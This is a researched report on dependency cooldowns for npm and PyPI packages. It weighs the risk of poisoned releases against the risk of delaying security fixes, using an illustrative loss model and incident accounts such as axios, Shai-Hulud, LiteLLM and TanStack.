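# Dependency Cooldowns and Urgent Security Fixes When AI Finds Vulnerabilities Quickly

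## How package updates spread and why both haste and delay carry risk

A dependency cooldown is a deliberate waiting period before a software project takes in new code from outside. The project's tools will not install or propose a new version of a package until it has been public for a set time, often three or seven days. The wait guards against attackers who take over a legitimate package and publish a malicious version under its name, because somebody usually notices such a version within hours or days. But the wait also delays security fixes, and attackers can exploit a flaw until the fix is installed. AI models that find and exploit flaws quickly increase that risk.

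### From upload to running service

Most programs need packages of other people's code, called dependencies. Programmers choose some of these themselves, but many more are included because other packages need them. Dependencies usually come from a registry, a public service that distributes packages, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python.

When a maintainer uploads a new version, or release, of a JavaScript package to npm, anyone can install it within seconds. Andrew Nesbitt, who has surveyed cooldown settings across package tools, attributes much of the trouble to the fact that npm and PyPI publish and distribute a release in a single step. Linux distributions separate these steps. On Debian, for example, an upload goes first to a branch called unstable and moves to the testing branch after two to ten days.

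Whether a project picks up 1.4.3 depends first on its version range. Each project's specification file lists its direct dependencies and the acceptable versions of each. Under a convention called semantic versioning, maintainers raise the third number for a bug fix, the second for a new feature and the first for a change that breaks existing users' code. In npm's notation, `~1.4.0` accepts only later bug fixes, while `^1.4.0` also accepts new features, up to but not including 2.0.0. If a project's developers wrote `^1.4.0` a year ago, their range already accepts 1.4.3, regardless of who uploaded it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which most projects used ranges that accept new versions in this way.

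A lockfile removes some of that openness. It records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, usually with a checksum for each file, so that the package manager, the tool that selects and downloads versions, can repeat the same selection in later installs. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a project that asks for `^11.1.0` of a parser and has 11.1.1 in its lockfile. The study found lockfiles in 81.4% of 4,859 popular, active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, though the share ranged from 99.7% among Go projects to 0.9% among Java projects that use the Gradle tool. Even with a lockfile, the installed versions can change, because `npm install` quietly overrides the lockfile if it conflicts with the specification file. The stricter `npm ci`, which is intended for automated testing and deployment,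 stops with an error instead.

Many installs use no lock at all. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a rough measure from an attack on LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models. The malicious versions received more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. That is about 780 downloads a minute, and LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700. PyPI concluded that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the newest version. These figures count downloads rather than machines, so a small number of busy build servers may account for much of the total.

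A project that does lock its versions stays on old ones until somebody changes the lockfile. Update bots automate this work. The two best known, Renovate and GitHub's Dependabot, check for new releases on a schedule and open a pull request, a proposed change that the project's developers can test, review and merge. In 2023 other researchers, whom Tanaka and colleagues cite, found that 56.2% of the schedules in Dependabot configurations were daily, and that other automation merged 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests. After the merge, a build server installs the locked versions and the team deploys the result. Until that deployment, the running service remains exposed to any flaw the update fixes.

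### Harm at installation

A poisoned release, meaning a malicious version published under the name of a legitimate package, can do harm during installation. Packages can carry install scripts, which are commands labelled preinstall, install or postinstall that the package manager runs while it sets the package up. A few packages need them to compile parts written in C or C++. For years npm ran these scripts by default for every dependency, direct or indirect. Nesbitt (2026) criticised this default in *npm's defaults are bad* because so few packages need them.

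An install script has the same access as the person or server that runs the installation. On a developer's laptop or a build server, this often includes passwords, cloud keys and tokens for publishing to a registry. The script can send these to an attacker before anyone starts the program. Testing the new version first does not help, since the test server has to install it too. PyPI describes attackers using stolen tokens to publish poisoned releases of other packages, whose users may then lose their own tokens.

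Since July 2026, npm has blocked install scripts unless a project explicitly allows them, as GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The package managers pnpm and Bun already did this. The change makes attacks harder, but malicious code can also run without an install script. Schneier's *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026) quotes a notice about a LiteLLM release containing a file that the Python interpreter runs every time it starts, even if no program loads LiteLLM. Other malicious code runs as part of the application. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes how an attacker hijacked two npm packages, chalk and debug, in September 2025 and released versions that rewrote cryptocurrency wallet addresses inside web applications.

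A malicious release can do harm as soon as one machine installs it, but a fix doesn't protect a running service until it has passed through every step needed to reach that service.

### Two exposure windows

The poisoned-release window runs from the publication of a poisoned release to its removal from the registry. Anyone who installs the package during that time may get the malicious code, but the poisoned release is no longer available afterwards. In the LiteLLM case, the first user reported the malware a little over an hour after publication, and PyPI took about as long again to block it.

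The unfixed-flaw window starts when a flaw or its fix becomes visible and ends when a project installs the fix where the vulnerable code runs. It can start before any official announcement, because fixes to open-source software are public and a reader can often work out what was wrong by comparing the old code with the new. In a comment on Brockmeier (2026), *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, roc argued that language models make it easier than ever to recognise a security fix this way and build an attack from it.

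The timeline below compares the two windows for a project with a three-day cooldown. The middle column follows the real attack on axios, a widely used npm package, on 31 March 2026. The 89-second figure comes from the security firm Huntress, as reported by Heffner in *patch fast let it bake*, and the five-minute figure comes from GitGuardian's *Renovate & Dependabot*. The right-hand column shows an invented case that starts on the same day.

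| Date in 2026 | Poisoned axios release (real) | Security fix for another package (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March, publication | Attacker publishes the release; window opens | Maintainer publishes the fix and so reveals the flaw; window opens |
| 89 seconds later | First known infection | |
| Within 5 minutes | Dependabot has carried the release to public projects | |
| Some hours later | npm removes the release; window closes | An attacker has compared the old code with the new |
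| 3 April | Cooldown would end, with nothing left to install | Cooldown ends; the bot proposes the fix |
| 4 April | | The team deploys the fix; window closes |

With the cooldown, the project never installs the axios release. The same cooldown also accounts for three of the four days that the service in the right-hand column runs with a known flaw.

Without a cooldown, the bots that save developers work by updating dependencies can also spread an attacker's release. GitGuardian counted 895 repositories that upgraded to the malicious axios version and 95 bot pull requests that merged automatically, some with no human involvement.

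It is harder to say in general how much risk the extra three days of delay add. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) recommends the practice but grants that an attacker could strike during any hour of delay. Commenters on Brockmeier's article disagreed about how often that happens. Roc pointed to web frameworks and consumer applications, which are exposed to the internet and need fixes immediately. farnz replied that attackers have limited capacity, so if they find it worthwhile to probe only 1% of sites a day, a site that waits a week has roughly a 7% chance of being probed. That estimate assumes that attackers choose sites at random, but farnz conceded that they target valuable sites first. Some flaws also allow an attack to spread by itself within minutes.

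### Version updates and security updates

Update bots already separate some fixes from routine version updates. For a version update, the bot checks the registry for a newer release and, as GitHub's *Dependabot version updates* explains, proposes a change to the latest version, even if nothing is wrong with the old one.

A security update begins with an advisory, a public record of a vulnerability that names the affected and fixed versions. According to GitHub's *About Dependabot security updates*, GitHub publishes the advisory and alerts projects that depend on an affected version, and Dependabot then checks whether the project can move to a fixed version without disrupting its other dependencies. If so, it opens a pull request for the lowest version that contains the fix. A security update may therefore propose 1.4.3 when a version update would propose 1.6.0.

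The distinction matters for cooldowns because the bots apply the wait only to version updates. Dependabot holds these for three days by default and opens security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* describes a similar exemption, a rule that lets a particular release through before its cooldown ends. Critical fixes can still be delayed, although GitHub's announcement says they "are never delayed". The exemption starts with the advisory, and a maintainer may publish a fix days before the advisory appears, or never ask for one. Until there is an advisory, the bot treats the fix as a version update and applies the cooldown to it.

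### Where cooldowns came from

The first cooldowns were meant to solve maintenance problems more than to stop attackers. Renovate introduced an option called `stabilityDays` in 2019. Tanaka and colleagues trace it to npm's policy of letting maintainers withdraw a release within 72 hours, which could break the build of a project that had already adopted the release. In June of the same year, another bot, Depfu, began delaying releases by a few days to a month. Nesbitt writes that its makers wanted to reduce the number of pull requests. Renovate later renamed its option `minimumReleaseAge`.

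The security argument became prominent in 2025. Dependabot gained a `cooldown` setting in July, with supply chain attacks as a stated reason, and pnpm and Yarn, another JavaScript package manager, added minimum ages in September. On 21 November, the developer William Woodruff published an essay that brought the argument to a wide audience. He examined ten attacks from 2024 and 2025 and found that attackers might prepare for weeks or months, but others usually discovered the malicious release within hours or days of publication. In eight of the ten attacks, this took less than a week. Woodruff reasoned that a seven-day cooldown would have protected a project from those eight, and a fourteen-day cooldown from all but one.

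Woodruff acknowledged that ten attacks make a very small sample. The next day, the pseudonymous blogger insanitybit (2025) objected in *on dependency cooldowns* that the figures reflect conditions in which attackers expect their targets to update quickly, and that nobody knows how attackers would behave if most targets waited. A related worry is that if everyone waits, nobody will be left to discover the malware. In a December follow-up, which Brockmeier summarises, Woodruff replied that security companies and registry staff look for malicious releases without having to fall victim to them, and that some people will always install early. His reply answers the worry about detection but leaves open how attackers would adapt, for instance by writing malware that lies dormant until the usual cooldown has passed.

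Cooldowns also create a problem for urgent fixes, which repair flaws that attackers are likely to exploit before an ordinary cooldown would end. In April 2026, the programmer Cal Paterson proposed that registries hold every new release in a queue before distributing it, so that individual projects would not have to set their own cooldowns. The first reader to comment on Brockmeier's report of the idea pointed out that security fixes would still need a way to bypass the queue. Attackers could abuse any such bypass. Roc observed that if maintainers can trigger instant upgrades, a malicious maintainer can too. insanitybit had already described how an attacker could put malicious code into a new release and then register a vulnerability in the previous version, so that the new release appears to be the fix.

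On the day it is published, a skilled attacker's malicious release looks very much like a real emergency fix. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a cooldown cannot distinguish the two because it measures only age. Sonatype sells an alternative to cooldowns, but the point is fair. A tool would need other evidence to tell the releases apart, and that evidence would have to be available within hours of publication.

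## A model of when waiting reduces total risk

A cooldown lowers one risk and raises another, so whether it reduces total risk depends on which change is larger. The formula below expresses both risks in the same units so they can be compared. The formula is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

### The expected loss from one release

Suppose a project installs every release d days after publication. If the release is poisoned and nobody has noticed by then, the project installs malware. If the release fixes a flaw, attackers have had d days to exploit that flaw in the project's running service. Multiplying the chance of each outcome by its cost, and adding the two results, gives the expected loss per release:

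`expected loss = p_m·S(d)·L_m + p_v·E(d)·L_v`

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `p_m` | Chance that a release is poisoned | 0.0001 |
| `S(d)` | Share of poisoned releases still undetected at age d | S(0) = 1, S(3) = 0.1 |
| `L_m` | Loss from installing a poisoned release | 100 |
| `p_v` | Chance that a release fixes an exploitable flaw | 0.01 |
| `E(d)` | Chance that attackers exploit the flaw during the wait | E(0) = 0, E(3) = 0.05 |
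| `L_v` | Loss from that exploitation | 10 |

The units of loss are arbitrary. In the example, a poisoned release causes ten times as much loss as an exploited flaw, but fixes for exploitable flaws are a hundred times as common as poisoned releases.

With no wait, no poisoned releases have been detected yet, and the project installs each fix immediately. The loss is 0.0001 × 1 × 100 = 0.01, all from malware. After a three-day wait, only a tenth of poisoned releases remain undetected, so the malware term falls to 0.001. The flaw term rises from zero to 0.01 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.005. The total loss is 0.006, which is 40% lower than with no wait.

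An extra day of waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the malware term by more than it increases the flaw term. By day three, 0.001 of malware loss remains. Extending the wait to a week cannot reduce the loss by more than that, and a rise of one percentage point in E would cancel the whole reduction.

System administrators faced a similar choice long before cooldowns. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) compared the falling risk that a security patch turns out to be defective with the rising risk of a break-in. They examined 136 entries in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and found patches for 112. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, and for half of these the first warning came within 17.5 days. The researchers suggested patching after either 10 or 30 days, where their curve of faults bends.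 But they had no usable figures for break-ins, so those waiting times reflect only the quality of the patches.

Their decision rule also differs from the one used here. They advised patching once the two expected costs are equal, but the total is not necessarily lowest at that point. In the example above, the flaw term is already five times the malware term on day three, yet waiting three days still gives a lower total than not waiting.

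### Adding an exemption

Any exemption will miss some urgent fixes and let some poisoned releases skip the wait. Let s be the share of urgent fixes that it correctly exempts, and a the share of poisoned releases that it wrongly exempts. GitHub's Dependabot holds back version updates but not security updates, so its s is roughly the share of urgent fixes that have an advisory as soon as they come out.

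The flaw term shrinks, because only the remaining 1 − s of urgent fixes have to wait:

`p_v·(1−s)·E(d)·L_v`

The malware term grows. The project installs the freed share a immediately, before anyone can detect the malware. The other 1 − a still wait, and a fraction S(d) of those get through:

`p_m·[a + (1−a)·S(d)]·L_m`

Compared with a plain cooldown, the exemption saves `s·p_v·E(d)·L_v`. Its cost is `a·p_m·(1−S(d))·L_m`. The factor 1 − S(d) appears because some of the wrongly freed releases would have outlasted the cooldown anyway, so the exemption does no additional damage there. An exemption therefore pays when

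`s·p_v·E(d)·L_v > a·p_m·(1−S(d))·L_m`

Suppose an exemption lets 80% of urgent fixes and 5% of poisoned releases skip the cooldown. The left side is then 0.004 and the right side is 0.00045, so the exemption reduces the total loss from 0.006 to 0.00245.

Now suppose attackers get faster, and the chance of exploitation within three days rises from 5% to 30% while everything else stays the same.

| Policy | Loss when E(3) = 0.05 | Loss when E(3) = 0.3 |
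|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Three-day cooldown | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| Three-day cooldown with exemption | 0.00245 | 0.00745 |

The plain cooldown was clearly better than not waiting, but now produces three times the loss. It becomes worse than not waiting once E(3) exceeds 0.09. With the exemption, the cooldown remains better until E(3) reaches about 0.43. Faster exploitation, measured in a later section, is therefore a stronger argument for a good exemption than against waiting.

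In the slower case, the exemption helps only if it frees less than 44% of poisoned releases. In the faster case, it beats the plain cooldown even if it frees all of them, but the plain cooldown is itself a bad policy there. To beat not waiting at all, the exemption has to keep a, the share of poisoned releases it frees, below one third. These thresholds matter because attackers partly control a. If they learn how to obtain an exemption, a figure of 5% measured on past malware will be far too low.

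### What the result depends on

The result depends heavily on the ratio between `p_m·L_m` and `p_v·L_v`, which is one to ten in the example but varies widely among real projects. Beattie and colleagues contrasted a company server behind a firewall with a public web server hosting a controversial political page, which is much more likely to be attacked. E might stay near zero for weeks on the company server, while even a day could be too long to wait on the public one. A team that runs both has little reason to give them the same cooldown.

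Claims about how well cooldowns work usually cover only the malware term. Brockmeier quotes William Woodruff's estimate of "an 80-90% reduction in exposure", which is based on the ten attacks he reviewed and corresponds to an S of 0.1 to 0.2 in the formula. The example cooldown has an S of 0.2, yet it reduces total loss by only 40% in the slower case and triples it in the faster one.

The shape of E over time also matters. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) compared update strategies against well-resourced attackers. Organisations that waited to test every new release ran the same risk of compromise as those that updated only after a CVE entry appeared, and only immediate updating did better. If packages follow the same pattern, E rises steeply at first and then flattens, so even a short wait loses most of the benefit of updating promptly. Many projects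 will never attract such attackers, though.

The formula has no term for ordinary bugs, which are another reason to wait. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier work showing that developers downgrade to an older version when a release is problematic. A project that adopts every release immediately has to make some of these downgrades, while one that waits may skip the broken version.

Finally, S(d) measures detection but ignores when the malware acts. GitHub concedes that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. For such attacks, S may still be close to 1 after three days, and waiting only adds to the flaw term.

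### Whether detection needs early victims

So far S(d) has not depended on how many projects wait. Beattie and colleagues, who advised delay, remarked in a note that it would become much less effective if everyone practised it, and added that fortunately they did not expect everyone to listen. That expectation is less safe now that update tools impose a wait by default.

Cal Paterson turned the same doubt into a moral objection in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026). He argues that people who never configured a cooldown serve as unpaid and unwitting beta testers. They install the malicious release, somebody notices the hack, and the registry removes the release before the waiting projects' cooldowns end. He accepts that cooldowns modestly benefit those projects, but considers them indefensible as a standard practice. He also thinks the protection is easy to lose by accident.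 A developer whose project has a cooldown could still have installed the LiteLLM malware by typing `pip install litellm` once outside that project.

Whether this arrangement is fair to early installers depends on how poisoned releases are detected. A project that waits infects no one, and an early installer would have received the same poisoned release if everyone else had installed it too. Waiting therefore makes early installers worse off only if it slows detection. It may even help them. One participant in a discussion carlana opened on the forum Lobsters argued that attacks become less profitable when most targets wait, so early installers should face fewer of them. This would lower `p_m` in the formula.

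Replying to Paterson in the same discussion, Woodruff agreed that cooldowns are a form of free-riding and said that this is the goal for mostly unpaid maintainers. But he argued that they free-ride on security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware first. By his account, scanning companies detected the attacks on LiteLLM and on Trivy, a security scanner, and although there were victims, timely discovery did not depend on them. The LiteLLM example is debatable because PyPI's incident report describes an early report from a user.

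Others have built on the same reasoning. *cargo_min_publish_age* (2026), a proposal to add a cooldown to Rust's package manager, lists automated scanning of new versions among its reasons for waiting. According to gem.coop (2026), a community-run server for Ruby packages, cooldowns would still work if every developer used them, because security companies would keep scanning the newest releases.

The argument is weaker for attacks that scanners miss. insanitybit points to the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, which was discovered after about five weeks because a system was running more slowly than expected. Only someone running the compromised version could have noticed the slowdown. insanitybit asks whether fewer early adopters would have meant fewer victims or a later discovery.

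The scanning also may not last. In a discussion of quad's *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, supporters of cooldowns said that vendors scan for publicity and that new companies would replace any that stopped. quad replied that vendors get publicity for discoveries in popular packages and may have little incentive to scan the rest. With phased rollouts, projects would adopt a release at different times. One participant argued that this has the same weakness as cooldowns, because each project is safer if it forces itself into a later phase, and as more do so, early detection becomes less likely and the first phase more dangerous.

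Existing detection records are not enough to settle this because nobody has observed S(3) in a large ecosystem where almost everyone waits. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, cites a 2026 survey by the security company Datadog in which 54% of JavaScript applications installed at least one dependency within a day of its release.

With E(3) at 0.05, a three-day wait carries the same total risk as not waiting when S(3) reaches 0.5, so detection within three days could fall from 90% of poisoned releases to just over half before the plain cooldown stopped being worthwhile. With faster exploitation, there is no such margin.

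Attackers could also increase S by keeping malware dormant until the wait is over. Datadog, which sells security monitoring, raises this risk too. Scanners that read the code might still find the malware, but scanners that run a package and watch what it does could detect nothing unusual.

### Moving the wait to the registry

Paterson's alternative, modeled on Debian, is an upload queue in which the registry itself holds back each new release. During the wait, the registry could run its own checks, give outside scanners access and show what changed in the built package. Volunteers could try the release early.

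The registry would also notify every maintainer that a release had entered the queue. Since many attackers publish with stolen credentials, the real maintainer might recognise an unauthorised release and stop it. Readers of Brockmeier's article disagreed about how often this would work. One pointed out that many packages have a single maintainer who works in their spare time and could easily miss a notice over a weekend. Another said he released his software so rarely that he would always notice the message.

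A queue addresses the free-rider objection because ordinary users cannot install a release until scanners have had time to examine it. It would also protect developers who run one-off install commands. A few registry operators would do the work, whereas cooldowns have to be built into every package manager and, where they are not the default, configured in every project.

Woodruff told Paterson that a queue was more correct than a user-side cooldown, but politically harder. Registry staff would have to decide which vulnerability fixes could skip the wait, and in his experience they would be reluctant to do this. Debian accepts packages from a limited set of trusted people, while anyone can publish on PyPI or npm. Paterson replied that most of the burden comes from the changeover, and that registries already remove malicious releases and coordinate responses to newly discovered flaws.

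To help with funding, he suggests that registries sell faster reviews to companies in a hurry. The automated checks would still have to finish, but a paid manual review would shorten the remaining wait. He adds that some registries already have money, since Microsoft owns npm and the foundation that runs PyPI recently received $1.5 million from the AI company Anthropic, partly for supply-chain security.

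Urgent fixes are the hardest problem. Attackers could abuse a bypass that lets fixes skip the queue. But without a bypass, attackers can study a fix while it waits, even when nobody has announced the flaw, as the commenter bnjemian pointed out in the Hacker News thread that pabs3 opened (2026). Paterson's public display of changes would make that easier.

Attackers can read a fix just as easily during an ordinary cooldown, since the registry has already published it. But a project that learns of the danger can override its own cooldown and install the fix. Under a strict queue, attackers can read the fix while defenders have no normal way to install it. If that raised E(3) from 0.05 to 0.3, the loss in the example would rise from 0.006 to 0.031 for every project at once. Debian avoids this by having a security team expedite urgent updates, which works as an exemption with human review.

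Restricting access to the queue would not remove the danger entirely. A participant in the Lobsters discussion predicted that a vetted group of researchers would eventually leak information, and that people would complain that a few companies controlled access. In *PyPi Typo-squatting*, a discussion of whether PyPI should delay new package names from appearing, another participant worried that attackers could fill a queue with spam and hold up legitimate releases.

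Delays can also add up across packages. A reader of Brockmeier's article described maintaining three or four packages that each depend on the one before. If every package had to wait three days before work on the next could start, a change to the first of four would take twelve days to reach users of the last. Another reader proposed that the registry let anyone download a queued version by specifying its version number, while ordinary updates continue to skip it. That would help maintainers and well-informed defenders, but not projects that rely on automatic updates.

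Some registries have adopted parts of the idea. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm is introducing scans of each new release before anyone can install it. The scan typically delays a release by about five minutes, or by 15 minutes or more at busy times, and npm can block a suspicious release or hold it for manual review. A wait this short adds almost nothing to E in the formula, because it barely delays urgent fixes.

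The benefit is harder to estimate. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* calls this the correct architecture but complains that npm has published no catch rate. Its author expects the scans to stop crude malware but miss attacks that start with a clean version and add the harmful code weeks later. He also doubts that npm can make decisions in five minutes and still include the human review it previously considered necessary. Holding doubtful cases longer could resolve that conflict if there are few enough of them.

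Ruby users can try a longer delay on a test server that gem.coop launched in January 2026, which leaves out every package release less than 48 hours old. A project opts in by changing its package download address, and can still get individual urgent fixes from the main server. PyPI has not introduced a comparable delay. In April 2026, Brockmeier found no announced plan for an upload queue there, and in July PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) described the Staged Previews feature as still awaiting standardisation.

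### Whether waiting creates trust

Sonatype also objects to judging non-urgent releases by age, arguing that even a 30-day-old release is not automatically safe. It would rather have its own product, Sonatype Firewall, inspect releases for unusual behaviour and quarantine suspicious ones, but it accepts a short cooldown as a reasonable fallback.

Sonatype is right that age alone proves nothing, because a release that nobody examines is as risky after a month as on the first day. But when others are examining releases, one that stays on the registry is less likely to be poisoned. In the example, 1 in 10,000 releases is poisoned at publication, compared with about 1 in 100,000 of those still on the registry after three days. A project that waits can therefore be more confident in a release without inspecting it.

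insanitybit, who had no product to promote in the November 2025 critique, called cooldowns a statistical mitigation in which users hope not to be among the unlucky group that gets hacked first. By August 2026, however, InfoQ (2026) was quoting a commenter of the same name in defence of cooldowns, on the grounds that they do not depend on updating detection rules or keeping pace with attackers' efforts to disguise code. This is true for the project that waits, which needs no scanner of its own. Somebody else's detection still has to succeed, or S never falls.

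The earlier critique proposed other measures. Package managers could run build tools in a sandbox, a restricted environment where code cannot read arbitrary files or contact arbitrary servers, and registries could require login methods that resist phishing. Sandboxing would reduce `L_m` and better logins would reduce `p_m`, so both would also change how long a project should wait. If a sandbox cut the loss from a poisoned release from 100 to 10, the example project would lose 0.001 per release without waiting and 0.0051 with a plain three-day cooldown, even against the slower attackers.

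## Incident reports of poisoned npm and PyPI releases

In the formula, the benefit of waiting depends on S(d), the share of poisoned releases still undetected at age d. The most detailed evidence about S comes from maintainers and registries that cleaned up after attacks. In the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026, most poisoned releases were online for only a few hours, so even a one-day cooldown would have kept them out. However, this evidence covers only attacks that somebody caught, and a few others lasted for weeks.

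### Stolen maintainer accounts

On 8 September 2025, Josh Junon, the maintainer of chalk and debug, received an email that seemed to come from npm and asked him to renew his two-factor login. He followed the link, and the attacker took over his account and published poisoned releases of 18 packages, including chalk and debug. A security company noticed them, and Junon and npm removed them after about two hours. Installing them did no harm by itself, because the code acted only inside a running web application. insanitybit reviewed nine attacks and found this kind of malware less common than malware that runs during installation. A team was mainly at risk if it rebuilt and deployed its application during those two hours.

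The attacker who compromised axios spent about two weeks deceiving its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes his account. Somebody posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a convincing Slack workspace. It had profiles, which he presumes were fake, of the company's staff and of other open-source maintainers. In a later video meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, which gave the attacker control of his computer and his npm credentials.

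The attacker published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026. About 40 minutes later, the attacker published 0.30.4, which carried the same malware to projects on an older branch. According to VentureBeat (2026), the attacker added one new dependency, plain-crypto-js, to each release and left axios's own source code unchanged. The dependency installed a program for controlling the victim's machine remotely.

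Outsiders noticed the malicious releases at around 01:00. Several people opened GitHub issues to warn others, but the attacker used Saayman's account to delete the issues. At 01:38 another axios contributor told the community about the deleted warnings and contacted npm. The security company StepSecurity also reported the releases to npm as malware. npm removed both releases at 03:15, so 1.14.1 was online for 2 hours and 54 minutes. Datadog Security Labs puts the removal ten minutes later.

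The number of installations is uncertain. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, or about 1.7 million in an ordinary period of that length, but many of those downloads are of older versions that projects have locked. The security firm Huntress confirmed 135 compromised systems among its customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes the attack to a North Korean group and helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries.

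### Stolen tokens that lead to more tokens

With the Shai-Hulud worm, attackers no longer had to deceive each maintainer separately. When a developer installed a poisoned package, the malware searched the machine for passwords and access tokens. If it found an npm token, it used the token to publish poisoned releases of other packages the developer maintained. Anyone who installed those could spread the worm further.

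Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) reports that the first wave took place on 14–16 September 2025 and affected more than 500 packages. A second wave on 21–23 November affected 492 packages with a combined 132 million monthly downloads. Its malware ran earlier in the installation process than the first wave's and could delete a user's home directory as a fallback. Security researchers raised the alarm in both waves.

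The worm posted stolen secrets in public GitHub repositories, so the number of those repositories roughly indicates how far it spread. Snyk counts more than 700 in September and 25,000 in November. But one victim can account for many repositories, and a victim whose machine held no GitHub token may have left none. Even the package counts are uncertain. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) counts more than 1,300 packages across the two waves and an earlier, much smaller attack on Nx, a set of tools for building JavaScript projects. That is several hundred more than Snyk's two package counts suggest.

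When a malicious package carries a worm, cooldowns also protect people who don't use them. A maintainer who waits three days before installing a package is unlikely to catch the worm and pass it on to everyone who uses that maintainer's packages. If many maintainers wait, the worm has fewer accounts through which to spread. The free-rider objection to cooldowns leaves out this benefit.

The LiteLLM attack of 24 March 2026 also followed from an earlier compromise. A group called TeamPCP had used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of the security scanner Trivy. Investigators suspect that LiteLLM's build process ran one of them, which exposed the token for publishing to PyPI. The group then released two poisoned versions of LiteLLM. PyPI reported 119,000 downloads before it blocked them, and few other cases have a usable count. Christian Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns: a simple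 supply chain fix* notes that the compromises of Trivy, LiteLLM and axios all took place within two weeks.

### The TanStack cascade

TanStack publishes a family of JavaScript libraries, one of which has over 12.7 million downloads a week. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published poisoned releases of 42 TanStack packages without stealing a password or an npm token. Tanner Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026), which he wrote for the project the same day, explains how.

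The attacker first proposed a change to one of TanStack's repositories. An automated workflow that measured how proposed changes affect the software's size ran the attacker's code without waiting for a maintainer's approval. The code had no permission to publish packages, but it could write to a cache, a store of downloaded files that the project's workflows share to save time. It saved a poisoned set of files there under the exact name that TanStack's release workflow would look up. The attacker then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it.

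Nearly eight hours later a maintainer merged an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned files, and the malware read a temporary publishing token from the build machine's memory. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC it used the token to publish 84 versions directly to npm, two for each package. Valsorda's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* had identified the same kind of workflow as a root cause of earlier attacks, including one on the Python package Ultralytics.

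Automated analysis flagged all 84 versions within six minutes, according to Snyk. Linsley says an outside researcher publicly reported the attack within about 20 minutes, but in his own timeline he lists the report at roughly 19:50, half an hour after the first releases. The maintainers confirmed the attack at about 20:00 and began deprecating the versions an hour later.

TanStack's maintainers could not remove most of the releases themselves, because npm does not let maintainers remove a version that other packages depend on. npm's staff had to remove them, and Linsley wrote that this added hours during which people could still install the malware. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that npm removed the files later that evening but does not give a time. OSV's advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), told users to go back to earlier versions. Most of these dated from 15 March,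 and a project with a cooldown would still have been using them.

The malware then spread in the same way as Shai-Hulud, whose code it shared. Snyk counted 373 malicious versions across 169 packages, including packages from the AI company Mistral and more than 40 from the automation company UiPath. The malware also installed a program that checked every minute whether the victim's stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the victim's home directory if it did not. Victims therefore had to remove that program before revoking the token, which is normally one of the first steps after a theft.

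Linsley listed the number of downloads among the open questions. Grafana Labs confirmed in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the attackers had reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems. According to Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, OpenAI disclosed that the attack had affected two employees' devices and that the attackers took a limited set of credentials from some of its internal source code repositories.

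*GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) described a similar attack in August that spread from one GitHub account to hundreds of packages. In October, Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reported another poisoned npm release.

### What a cooldown would have blocked

A cooldown blocks a poisoned release if the registry removes it before it reaches the minimum age. The table shows the results of that test for the attacks above and for two older ones that lasted longer, ctx and event-stream, assuming the cooldown covers indirect dependencies and the package manager enforces it.

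| Attack | Time online | One day | Three days | Seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | About 4 hours | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | About 2 hours | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Up to about 3 days | Uncertain | Probably blocked | Blocked |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Up to about 3 days | Uncertain | Probably blocked | Blocked |
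| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| axios, March 2026 | 2 hours 54 minutes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| TanStack's own packages, May 2026 | Several hours | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| ctx, May 2022 | About 10 days | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| event-stream, 2018 | 52 days | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The Shai-Hulud entries are uncertain because their dates cover a whole wave of releases. Many of those releases probably lasted only hours, but nobody has published removal times for all of them. A release published on the first day and removed on the last would have outlasted a one-day cooldown and might have nearly outlasted a three-day one.

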